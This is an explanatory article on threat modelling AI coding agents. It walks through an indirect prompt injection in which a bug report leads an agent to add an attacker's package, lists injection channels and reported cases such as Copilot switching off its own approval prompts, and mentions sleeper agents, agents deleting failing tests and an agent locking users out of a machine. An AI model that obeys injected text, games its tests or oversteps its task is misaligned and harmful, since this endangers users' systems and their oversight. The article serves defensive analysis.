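# Threat modelling AI agents: attacks on the agent and attacks on the system it builds

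## What is a threat model, and what changes when an agent writes the software?

Threat modelling means examining a system's design for ways someone could abuse it and deciding what to do about each one. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what the system's owners want to protect, who might attack it, how, and what the owners do about it. Microsoft has had documented methods for this since 1999, as Shostack (2008) recounts in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*. For most of the time since then, analysts could assume that people wrote the software, but coding agents have changed that. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions. A coding agent's tools let it edit files, run commands and submit changes to a program. A company that uses one gives an attacker two targets, the agent itself and the software it builds, which security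 analysts would call the product.

Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for threat modelling. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues explain that a tester may reasonably ignore a failure that would happen by chance once in a billion uses, but an attacker can deliberately set up the exact conditions for it. They also acknowledge that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and that even the word "threat" is open to interpretation.

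*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, which everyday speech often confuses. A threat is anything that could happen, through malice or otherwise, with an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. For example, the possibility that a stranger could read a customer's order history is a threat. The vulnerability might be a page that never checks who is asking, and the attack would be typing someone else's order number into the address bar. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* (Shostack + Associates) notes that some security people also say "threat" when they mean the attacker. "Adversary" is a safer word for that person. An asset is something of value that needs protection. The examples in Microsoft's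 *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include passwords, credit card data, customer trust and the integrity of the software supply chain in a development environment. The last of these matters a good deal once an agent works in that environment.

### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and now runs a consultancy, reduced the practice to four questions between 2006 and 2014. He says they organise most modern work in the field. Shostack (2024) is particular about their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

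He begins with "What are we working on?" and prefers it to "What are we building?", because the second question can lead a team to analyse everything, including finished parts that are hard to change. The word "we" also matters to him, because separate teams often build a mobile app and the server behind it, and each does best to focus on the threats to its own part. He considers the objection that some threats are visible only when someone looks at the whole system, but replies that as the view widens, the team can act on a smaller share of its findings. That is probably right for an app and its server. It is less convincing when one team looks after a shop's website and another looks after the agent that rewrites it.

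The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain, so that people who don't know security jargon can answer it. Methods such as STRIDE, described below, help people answer it. The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Sometimes the best response is to drop a feature. For example, a company that stops collecting pictures of customers' identity papers no longer has to guard them.

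The last question is "Did we do a good job?" It started as a mechanical check of whether the team had drawn a diagram and found any threats. It grew to cover whether the team fixed what it found and whether the exercise was worth the time. Shostack suggests asking participants if they would repeat the exercise.

### Drawing the system

In an online shop, for example, customers log in, order goods, and report faults in the site through a bug report form. The shop's developers would usually describe what they are working on with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Processes are running programs. Data stores are files and databases. Data flows are arrows that show where information moves. Interactors are the people and outside services at the edges of the system, beyond its owners' control.

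The shop's diagram has one interactor, the customer; one process, the web application; and two data stores, the customer database and the issue tracker, which is the list of bug reports. Five flows connect them. The customer sends requests to the application, which sends pages back. The application also writes to the database, reads from it, and passes each bug report to the tracker.

Threat modellers mark trust boundaries on such a diagram with dotted lines, which show where data or control passes between parts that the owners trust to different degrees. The standard example is the border between the public internet and a private network. According to Microsoft's guidance, calls across a boundary often need authentication, and the receiving side may need to validate the data or refuse it. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of the diagram because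 trust depends on the purpose. For example, most people trust a dentist to treat their teeth but not to change their spark plugs.

In the shop, the line runs between the customer and the web application. The browser is on the customer's side, even though the shop wrote the page it displays. Hernan and colleagues illustrate the same issue with an invented company that collects sales figures from its sales staff's laptops. Their first diagram shows the programs on the laptops in detail. The improved one shows the laptops only as interactors, because an attacker on that side doesn't have to use the company's programs or follow its protocol.

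### STRIDE

Once the team has drawn the diagram, it needs a way to find threats that does not depend on what its members happen to remember. The best-known method is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which violates one property that a secure system should have. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set it out in a memo dated 1 April 1999, for the Microsoft teams that made products such as Windows, Exchange and Office. The memo appeared in an internal journal called *Interface* and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for more than a decade. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, the documentation for its current threat modelling software, still uses the same six categories.

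| Threat | Property it violates | At the shop | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger logs in as a customer | Interactors, processes |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters an order on its way to the database | Flows, stores, processes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order and no record proves otherwise | Interactors, processes |
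| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One customer reads another's address | Flows, stores, processes |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests keeps buyers out | Flows, stores, processes |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An ordinary customer gets into the staff's refund page | Processes |

The last column is the basis of a method called STRIDE per element. For each element of the diagram, the analyst asks only about the threats that apply to that kind of element. The shop needs 29 questions: two about the customer, six about the web application, six about the two stores and fifteen about the five flows. Microsoft used to ask its developers just to brainstorm from the diagram. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, reports that the exercise went a lot better with some structure.

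Many of the 29 take only a minute. A flow that crosses the internet deserves more effort than one between two programs on the same machine, but Hernan and colleagues would not skip the internal flow entirely, because the programs may actually run on separate machines, or may do so later. They also advise readers not to worry too much about which category a threat belongs in. For example, if someone locks a salesperson out by deleting an entry from a list, they classify it as tampering but accept that it could also be called denial of service.

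They caution, however, that an analyst who has dealt with every threat to every component can argue that the system is secure but cannot prove it, because components that are safe individually may not be safe together. Joining systems into a larger one often creates new threats, usually because it breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. Microsoft similarly warns in its current guidance that STRIDE helps novices who do not know the categories but can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. It therefore tells teams to write down their security assumptions and challenge them. One of its sample assumptions is that the open-source packages in a product contain no malicious code.

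Before the shop uses an agent, one assumption of this kind, too obvious to write down, is that bug reports are for people to read. A report may be rude, wrong or dishonest, but it cannot change the shop's code by itself, because a developer reads it and decides what to change.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a command on its own. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one widely used coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input.

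*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in OpenAI's agent, Codex. The harness first assembles a long text called the prompt. It contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, the agent's file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user or the project, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

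The model reads all this and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. An agent told to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Bolin mentions that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

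For security, the important step is appending. In Codex, the old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one, so a file the agent opened at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth. The harness replaces the text with a shorter version only when it nears the limit of what the model can take, called the context window. Engineers also use "context window" for the text inside it, which is what matters to an attacker. In Claude Code, that text includes the conversation, files the agent has opened, command output, the project's instruction file and notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. Text written by a stranger can therefore appear a few lines from the developer's instructions.

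The harness can have wide powers. Anthropic says the agent can do whatever the user can do from the command line, subject to the permissions the user sets. Limits on those powers may have gaps. For example, the sandbox that Codex describes to its model, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Bolin notes that tools users connect from outside have to enforce their own restrictions.

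In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in a model's input to make the model do what the attacker wants. The injection is direct when the attacker enters the text through the agent's interface, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent fetches, such as a web page, a document or a bug report.

Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and compared injected text in a retrieved document to arbitrary code that the application runs. A later paper, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), distinguishes between a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to direct the agent, but its text can still do so. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current models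 enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt.

### The shop with an agent in it

Now suppose the shop gives its bug reports to a coding agent. The harness fetches new reports from the issue tracker and puts them into the context window. The model proposes tool calls to read and edit the shop's source code repository and run the tests, and the harness carries them out. When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the code. Some companies would have a developer read the pull request before merging it, and others would merge it because the tests passed. A program called a deployment pipeline then builds the merged code and installs it on the shop's servers.

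The diagram gains one data store (the repository) and four processes (the harness, the model, the test runner and the pipeline). It also gains nine flows. Reports go from the tracker to the harness. The harness exchanges text with the model, the repository and the test runner, with one flow in each direction. Code goes from the repository to the pipeline, then to the web application. The element-by-element count of questions rises from 29 to 83.

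The diagram has changed more in shape than in size, because data can now flow in a loop. Bug reports used to stop at the tracker. Now text that a customer types into the web application can pass through the tracker, the harness, the model, the repository and the pipeline, and return as part of the application's code.

The diagram also needs a second trust boundary, between the tracker and the harness. On the old diagram, a report crosses the dotted line once, at the form, where the application can check its length and strip out anything that would run as a script in a browser. The report then sits in the tracker, on the trusted side, but its text still comes from a stranger, and the agent is about to read it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* supports adding the second boundary. It calls the assembly of the prompt a security boundary in its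 own right, and recommends treating every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

The first target is the product, which consists of the web application and the customer database. A product threat model protects customers' accounts, their payment details and the shop's ability to take orders. The second target is the agent's side, which consists of the harness, the model and everything the harness can reach. An agent threat model protects the integrity of the repository, the passwords and keys on the machine where the agent runs, and the agent's right to propose changes. People disagree about where an agent belongs among the diagram's symbols and whether STRIDE needs an extension to deal with it. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* counts an agent as a process, data store, data flow and actor at once.

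Two dishonest customers show the difference. Both want other people's personal data.

One attacker goes to the login form. She tries passwords that leaked from another site, or types a fragment of database code into the name field, hoping the application will pass it to the database as a command. These are attacks on the product, and she can try them whether a person or an agent wrote the form. They cross the original trust boundary, between the customer and the web application. Threat modellers have known about such attacks for decades. In STRIDE, using a stolen password is a form of spoofing, and Kohnfelder and Garg already listed the successful use of false credentials in that category in 1999. The familiar defences are a limit on login attempts, a second proof of identity, and a database query that keeps the input separate from the command.

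The other customer logs in under his own name and files a bug report. In it he describes a believable fault in the checkout page on certain phones and states that the fix is to add a software package, which he controls, to the shop's code. The form correctly accepts the report, because it is a text of normal length from a genuine customer. The harness fetches it. If the model follows the advice, it proposes an edit that adds the package, and the harness makes the edit because it is built to edit the repository. The tests pass, the pull request is merged, and the pipeline installs the package on a server that can read the customer database.

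This man never had access to the shop's repository or machines. *Takedown* (2025), a paper on exploits against coding agents, makes the same distinction between two adversaries. The first can reach the files in the developer's workspace, and the security of programming tools has traditionally dealt with this kind. The second cannot reach the developer's machine, and influences the agent only when the agent or its user happens to retrieve content that he controls. The man with the bug report is the second kind, and he needs only the form that the shop offers to every customer.

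If the woman's database code succeeds at the login form, a developer can find the faulty line in the shop's program and fix it. The man's report doesn't exploit a faulty line. The form, the tracker and the database may all have worked as designed, and a product threat model that covered each of them correctly could still have missed his attack.

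## Who attacks an agent, and what do they control?

An adversary model is the part of a threat model that states what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. The man who filed the bug report controlled only its text, and could not edit the harness, give the agent new tools or widen its permissions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes this kind of attacker as someone who controls content but not code. It makes sense to begin an adversary model with him because he only needs to control some text that the agent will read. The paper's examples of such text include web pages, emails, support tickets, product descriptions, the output of earlier tool calls and messages from other agents.

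The attacker wants the agent to make a tool call that has real effects, with details he chooses. In Mellafe Zuvic's running example, a payment agent has the authority to change which account receives a merchant's money. The attacker lacks that authority, so he tries to get the agent to change the account to his own. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges induces it to use them on his behalf.

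Mellafe Zuvic places the harness and the tools inside the trust boundary but the language model outside it, even though the application's owners chose the model. His reason is that the model's output may depend on text from strangers. On the shop's diagram, this would add a dotted line between the model and the harness. A tool call that crosses the line is only a proposal, and the harness needs a reason other than the model's request to carry it out.

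He also tested LangChain, a framework for building agents, with a fixed tool call that sends the merchant's money to an attacker's account. The call stood in for the output of a manipulated model. LangChain's default code carried it out, because the account number had the right format and no default step checked whether the agent was allowed to use that account. The merchant was a mock-up, and the test assumes that the attacker has already manipulated the model, so it shows the consequence of manipulation but not its likelihood.

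### Can the attacker change the rules?

Mellafe Zuvic assumes that the attacker cannot change the policy, meaning the operator's rules, such as the list of permitted accounts and spending limits. This requires that no part of the policy come from the model's output, even indirectly, and even if someone used the model to draft the rules long before the attack. If the model can write the list of permitted accounts, anyone who can influence the model can write it too.

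It is harder to guarantee that an attacker cannot alter a coding agent's policy than a payment agent's, because editing files is a coding agent's job and its own settings are often files. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot. An attacker who controlled only the text of an issue or a code comment could get Copilot to edit a settings file so that it stopped asking the user to approve its tool calls. An analyst who writes "cannot alter the policy" in an adversary model should therefore check which files the agent can write to.

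### Position, knowledge, goal and persistence

Other attackers can do more than the man with the bug report. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) classifies attackers along four dimensions. Chu notes that most earlier surveys describe attackers only by their goals.

An attacker's position is the access they have to the system or to what it depends on. An external attacker has no access to the system and can only leave content where the agent may find it. A semi-trusted attacker, such as a malicious user, has legitimate but limited access. A supply-chain attacker can compromise something the agent depends on, such as its model, a tool or the framework.

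An attacker's knowledge ranges from black box to white box. A black-box attacker sees only the system's inputs and outputs. A gray-box attacker knows how the system is put together but not the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A white-box attacker has full access.

The attacker's goal is to extract private data (confidentiality), change what the agent does (integrity) or stop it from working (availability). The last dimension is persistence, which is whether the attacker tries once or runs a campaign over many sessions.

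The man with the bug report is semi-trusted in a product threat model, because he has an account at the shop, but external in an agent threat model, because that account gives him no access to the agent. His goal also depends on the target. He wants to break the integrity of the agent, so that it adds his package, and through that the confidentiality of the customer database. An analyst who records only one of these goals will probably choose the wrong defence.

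An attacker can also learn a good deal without special access. Anyone who has read OpenAI's account of the Codex loop, for example, has gray-box knowledge of that agent. It would be unwise to base a threat model on the assumption that strangers don't know how the harness works.

Chu places two better-known attacks on the same scale, and both require far more access than an attack through a bug report form. GCG uses a model's internal calculations to find a string of text that overrides its training. An external attacker can use it and needs only one attempt, but it requires white-box access to a model. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. An attacker needs a supply-chain position and access to the training to make one.

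Persistence also involves the delay between planting an attack and the harm it does. Both can happen within a single model call or a single session, or they can be weeks apart if the agent saves the attacker's text in its memory and reads it again later. Chu points out that this last case is hard to investigate because the planting looks like an ordinary write to memory, the harm begins with an ordinary read, and no single session contains both. A developer who examines only the session in which the agent misbehaved will find no sign of an outside attacker. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions, so what is known about them comes mostly from individual demonstrations.

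### Whose honesty does the agent depend on?

A team can also start from the people and systems the agent relies on and ask what happens if one of them is dishonest. Chu lists six: the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers, and the environment, which means any content the agent's tools return. A defence that assumes all six are honest is unsound.

In a typical deployment the developer has the most authority, followed by the operator, the user and finally the environment. Chu argues that most agents trust the environment far more than its place in this order justifies, and attributes every attack in the survey that works through tools to this one mistake. This is a strong claim that rests on one person's classification of 116 papers, though it does fit the case of the shop's bug report.

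Sometimes the attacker is a colleague. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, an agent that people direct through instant messages. Its adversary model includes a malicious tenant, an authorised user of a shared installation who tries to read other users' memory or run commands outside his own area. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a contractor who is allowed to use the company's agent but not to see another team's repository. He can type instructions directly to the agent, which may be able to read that repository.

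### The attacker on the network

Designers of communication protocols have long worked with a different adversary, the Dolev-Yao attacker, named after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. This attacker controls the network and can intercept messages, change them, replay old ones and insert new ones. The usual defences are encryption and digital signatures.

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) gives this attacker three more powers. It studies the protocols that agents use, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents pass tasks to one another.

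One of the new powers is prompt injection through a tool's output. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the message in transit. The shop's tracker can send the man's report to the harness over a secure connection, and the report will arrive exactly as he wrote it.

Another is capability inflation. Tools and agents describe what they can do in a document called a manifest, and the attacker forges or exaggerates one to gain access the agent was never supposed to have. This works because the protocols do not cryptographically tie a manifest to its issuer.

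The remaining power is delegation amplification, in which one agent passes another more authority than it has itself. Zheng and Zhang express the rule that this breaks as a condition on sets:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

When one agent delegates to another, it must pass on only capabilities it originally had. For example, if the shop's coding agent may edit the repository but not deploy code, it must not be able to give a helper agent the right to deploy. According to Zheng and Zhang, A2A has no way to detect or prevent such a delegation.

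The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the network. The man with the bug report has no control over the shop's network and can't even read its messages, but he doesn't need to. Network security is also the part that agent protocols specify most fully. Zheng and Zhang compared four protocols across six layers, and transport security was the only layer that all four specified completely.

The network attacker still belongs in the threat model. Maloyan and Namiot define three levels of attacker for coding assistants, and the network attacker is the most capable. At the lowest level, an attacker can place content in issues, code comments or web pages. A tool publisher can also distribute tools and extensions. A network attacker can do all of this and intercept traffic. If a team reuses an old threat model, that model may well cover the network attacker thoroughly but leave out the other two.

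Zheng and Zhang also studied programs that connect two protocols. In their model, text injected through a tool on the MCP side can expand what agents delegate to each other on the A2A side, and an analyst who examines either protocol alone would miss this effect. Hernan and colleagues described the same problem in ordinary software. The results in *AgentRFC* are preliminary, and some are still under confidential disclosure.

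### Threat snapshots

An adversary model describes an attacker, but an analyst needs something more specific to test whether the attacker would succeed. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) proposes the threat snapshot, which describes a single call to the model at which an attack could take effect. One call is enough because the harness sends the whole context each time, and that context contains everything that could influence the model's next output.

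A snapshot describes the agent and what it can do, and records its state at one moment, including the full context before any attack. It also describes the threat: how the attack arrives, what the attacker wants, where their text goes in the context, and how to score the result between 0 and 1.

Formally, let C be the clean context and m(C) the model's output. The attacker's text turns C into a poisoned context C′, and the attacker has exploited the model if m(C′) differs from m(C). Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it would count a harmless comment that changed one word of the answer, and might count ordinary randomness in the model's output. The score matters more, because it measures how close the output came to what the attacker wanted.

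In an example from Bazinska and colleagues, a coding assistant's harness automatically loads rule files into the assistant's context. These files contain standing instructions for a project. An attacker poisons one of them so that the assistant will add a malicious package to the code it writes.

The snapshot describes the assistant's general abilities and its current state, in which it is reviewing code. The recorded context contains its tool definitions, selected messages and project files, with a placeholder for the poisoned file. The attack is indirect because the text arrives in a file rather than from the user, and its objective is to get one particular package into the code. To run the test, the analyst puts the attacker's text in the placeholder and calls the model. Another language model can then judge whether the assistant added the package or planned to.

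The attacker with the bug report has the same goal. To model his attack, the analyst would move the placeholder from the rule file to the bug report and keep the scoring the same. The results might differ a lot, since the model may give more weight to a project's standing instructions than to a report it has fetched.

A snapshot covers only what the model does, not whether the harness would block the edit, the tests would fail or a developer would notice. Bazinska and colleagues leave these out to separate the weaknesses of models from those of the software around them. They represent a longer attack as a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs. If the shop used another model to review pull requests, that model's approval would need its own snapshot. The deployment pipeline would not, because it installs the package without calling a model.

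### When there is no attacker

Agents can also cause harm without any attacker. In an example from Deng and colleagues, OpenClaw received a basic request for a security check, then changed the firewall and stopped services until nobody could reach the machine. Each step had some justification. The result would look much like sabotage to the machine's owner, but a threat model has to treat it differently because there was no attacker.

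The US government has drawn this distinction twice in 2026. In January the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, asked the public for advice on securing agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and divides the rest into three classes. The first is attacks through hostile data, during training or in use, which includes indirect prompt injection. The second is models with deliberately placed backdoors. The third is uncompromised models that still behave in ways that threaten security, for example by specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose. A coding agent told to make the tests pass might delete the failing test.

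In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring novel threats and that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. The commenters were volunteers, so their views may not represent the field.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the January document used "AI". President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term on 29 September. It covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains, so an "SI agent" in the guidance is an AI agent.

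According to the National Law Review, the guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If an attacker causes the action through prompt injection or a backdoor, the agencies count it as instructed.

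The shop never told its agent to add the malicious package, but the man with the bug report did, so the edit counts as instructed and is not a control incident. If the agent had deleted a failing test on its own initiative, the deletion would be uninstructed, and it could be a control incident if it were serious enough and broke the shop's rules.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection. It does, but the gap is probably smaller than it sounds. If someone hijacks an agent and uses it to break into a system, the break-in is still a cybersecurity incident, which older guidance covers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its main incident guidance along similar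 lines, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

People who respond to an incident see a strange edit or a missing file, and at first they don't know whether someone instructed the agent to make the change. To find out, they need records of what the agent had read beforehand, possibly in an earlier session. If the organization hasn't kept those records, it may never be able to tell.

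The cause makes no difference to some defences. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a malicious tool call looks the same to the harness whether it comes from an injection or a backdoor, so one check can refuse both. The same check could also refuse a harmful call that nobody prompted. Other defences do depend on the cause. The shop could stop the man by keeping bug reports away from the agent, but that would not stop an agent from deleting tests on its own.

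### What a coding agent reads, and who can write it

An attacker who controls only content needs a channel into the context window. The table lists the main channels for a coding agent and draws much of its material from Maloyan and Namiot. Their catalogue is more useful as an overview than as a count, since they report 42 attack techniques in the abstract and 31 in the list of contributions.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Reported case and effect |
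|---|---|---|
| Repository files | The owner, and anyone whose changes the owner has merged | A code comment could lead Copilot to switch off its approval prompts; Microsoft patched this in August 2025 (Maloyan and Namiot) |
| Issues and comments | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | A GitHub issue led an agent to disclose private data (Maloyan and Namiot) |
| Rule files | Anyone who can change the repository, and authors of rule files that developers copy | Poisoned rule files made coding tools run an attacker's commands (Maloyan and Namiot) |
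| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher, sometimes even after the user has approved the tool | A poisoned description directed an agent to read stored credentials (Maloyan and Namiot) |
| Skills and plugins | Their publishers, and anyone who compromises the place that distributes them | A planted skill silently replaced a legitimate one in OpenClaw (Deng and colleagues, 2026) |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the page, document or service that the tool consults | A web page overrode the user's request in OpenClaw (Deng and colleagues, 2026) |
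| Memory | The agent itself, and through it anyone whose text it reads | A planted rule made OpenClaw refuse harmless requests in later sessions (Deng and colleagues, 2026) |

The middle column often contains more people than a team expects. Most developers know that strangers can write in a public issue tracker, but fewer realise that a stranger may have written a rule file (often named AGENTS.md), because it looks like configuration. A developer who downloads an unfamiliar project and opens it in a coding tool may load the project author's standing instructions from this file along with the code.

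Tool descriptions are even easier to overlook, because they are in the prompt before the agent has fetched anything and the user may never read them. Maloyan and Namiot also describe the "rug pull", in which a publisher changes how a tool behaves after the user has approved it. A review at installation does not cover these later changes.

In the GitHub case, it matters both who can write and what the agent can read. The attacker could write only in an issue, but the agent had an access token that covered private repositories, and GitHub's MCP server did not ask for confirmation before each file access. Someone with no access to the private data could therefore reach it through an agent that could read both the issue and the private repositories. The company could have greatly reduced what the attacker could reach by giving the agent a token for the public repository only.

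A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent to do a particular kind of task. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of the community-made skills it examined. Most of these vulnerabilities may well be honest mistakes, but an attacker can still exploit them.

Memory differs from the other channels because an outsider doesn't need to write to it directly. The attacker gets text into another channel, and the agent saves it to memory. An attack that would have ended with the session can then affect the next one, which moves the attacker from a single attempt towards a campaign on Chu's persistence dimension, without any more work.

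### Flaws in the harness

All of these channels depend on the model acting on what it reads. Other attacks on agents exploit ordinary software flaws in the harness and don't require manipulating the model.

For example, a harness might start programs listed in a project's configuration as soon as a developer opens the folder. A malicious project could then run its own code before the model receives its first prompt. The Datadog case of August 2026 was of this type. Other attacks exploit plugin loading. Pinning a plugin fixes it to one version, usually one that somebody has checked, but this protects the user only if the harness verifies that it is loading that version. In the Plugin4Shell case of September 2026, the harness did not verify this.

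OpenClaw has similar weaknesses. Deng and colleagues report that it loads plugins without strict integrity checks, and that users can turn off both plugin signature checks and the sandbox. Zheng and Zhang found that a protocol connecting code editors to coding agents lets agents read and write files without limiting which ones, so an agent could overwrite a file that the computer runs automatically.

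Ordinary threat modelling can find flaws like these. A data flow diagram shows plugins moving from the plugin store to the harness, and an analyst using STRIDE would ask whether someone could tamper with them on the way. A program that starts when a folder is opened crosses a trust boundary between the project's author and the developer's machine. The analyst can spot either problem without knowing anything about language models, and the harness's developers can fix it in code.

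A team can tell the two kinds of attack apart by asking whether the attack would still work if the model ignored everything strangers wrote. If it would, the flaw is in the ordinary software. Common labels can hide this difference. Chu discusses two real incidents that share a category in a list of AI security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. In one, a malicious MCP server for the email service Postmark secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. In the other, project files led GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. Chu recommends verifying what the company installs for the Postmark case and isolating what tools return for the Copilot case, and neither measure would stop the other attack.

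Some attacks need weaknesses in both the model and the harness. The Copilot attack that switched off the approval prompts required a model that would follow a stranger's text and a harness that let the agent edit its own settings. Microsoft addressed the weakness in the harness. According to Maloyan and Namiot, automatic approval has required an explicit action by the user since August 2025, so a manipulated model can no longer turn it on by itself.

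## Why can a context window not be guarded like other input?

Microsoft could fix the harness in the Copilot case, but nobody has yet found a similar fix for a model that follows a stranger's text. Web developers have dealt with hostile text in forms for decades, but the problem is different here because of how a model takes in what it reads.

### One sequence of tokens

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses a bug-fixing agent as its example. The developer writes a prompt, p, which tells the model to inspect a bug report and fix the relevant issues. The harness appends the report, d, to the prompt, and the model F computes F(p‖d).

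A program called a tokenizer then splits the joined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that this lookup depends only on the token. The word "install" gets the same numbers whether the shop's developer or a stranger wrote it.

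At each later stage, the model updates the numbers at a given position by taking a weighted sum over the text so far, an operation called attention. Pant and colleagues split the sum in two:

update = (contribution of trusted positions) + (contribution of untrusted positions)

A model cannot fix a bug without giving some weight to the bug report, so the words of the stranger who wrote the report enter the same calculation that produces the next tool call.

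Role labels such as system and user do not change this, because they reach the model as tokens in the same sequence. The model treats the text under each label differently because of its training, and no program enforces the difference.

### What a parameterised query does

The shop's web application has to look up customers by name. Its developer could write a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, and paste in whatever the customer typed:

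`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ann'`

The quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. If the woman at the login form types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the joined text becomes:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

In this attack, called SQL injection, the database treats her first quotation mark as the end of the name and the rest of her input as a further condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer.

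A parameterised query prevents it. The application first sends `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and the database parses this, working out the command's grammar and noting that one value is missing. The application then sends the name separately. If the woman types the same characters now, the database looks for a customer with exactly that text as a name and finds nobody. This works for every possible input because the database has finished parsing before the input arrives.

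A model processes the developer's prompt and the bug report together as one sequence of text, so the report can alter the effect of the instructions that came before it. No earlier step turns the prompt into a fixed command with a gap for the report. The developer can add a sentence telling the model to treat the report only as data, but that sentence is part of the same sequence, and the report can alter its effect too.

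### The confused deputy

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article from December 2025, David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase alludes to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy says he changed only inessential details.

Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The company wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

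Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to ask for that. Checking for the billing file isn't enough, because the directory holds other sensitive files. He argues that the underlying problem is that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the company, and no way to express which one it was using. His remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also authorises the program to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply one for it.

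The shop's agent is in a similar position when it edits the repository on a customer's advice. But a programmer could fix Hardy's compiler by using separate capabilities for writing statistics and debugging output, because the compiler did these at different points in its code. A model produces every tool call by the same calculation over all the text, so David C thinks the confused deputy problem can be cured in classical programs but not in language models.

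### Does it follow that nobody can eliminate these attacks?

David C writes in one place that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". His argument supports the first claim better.

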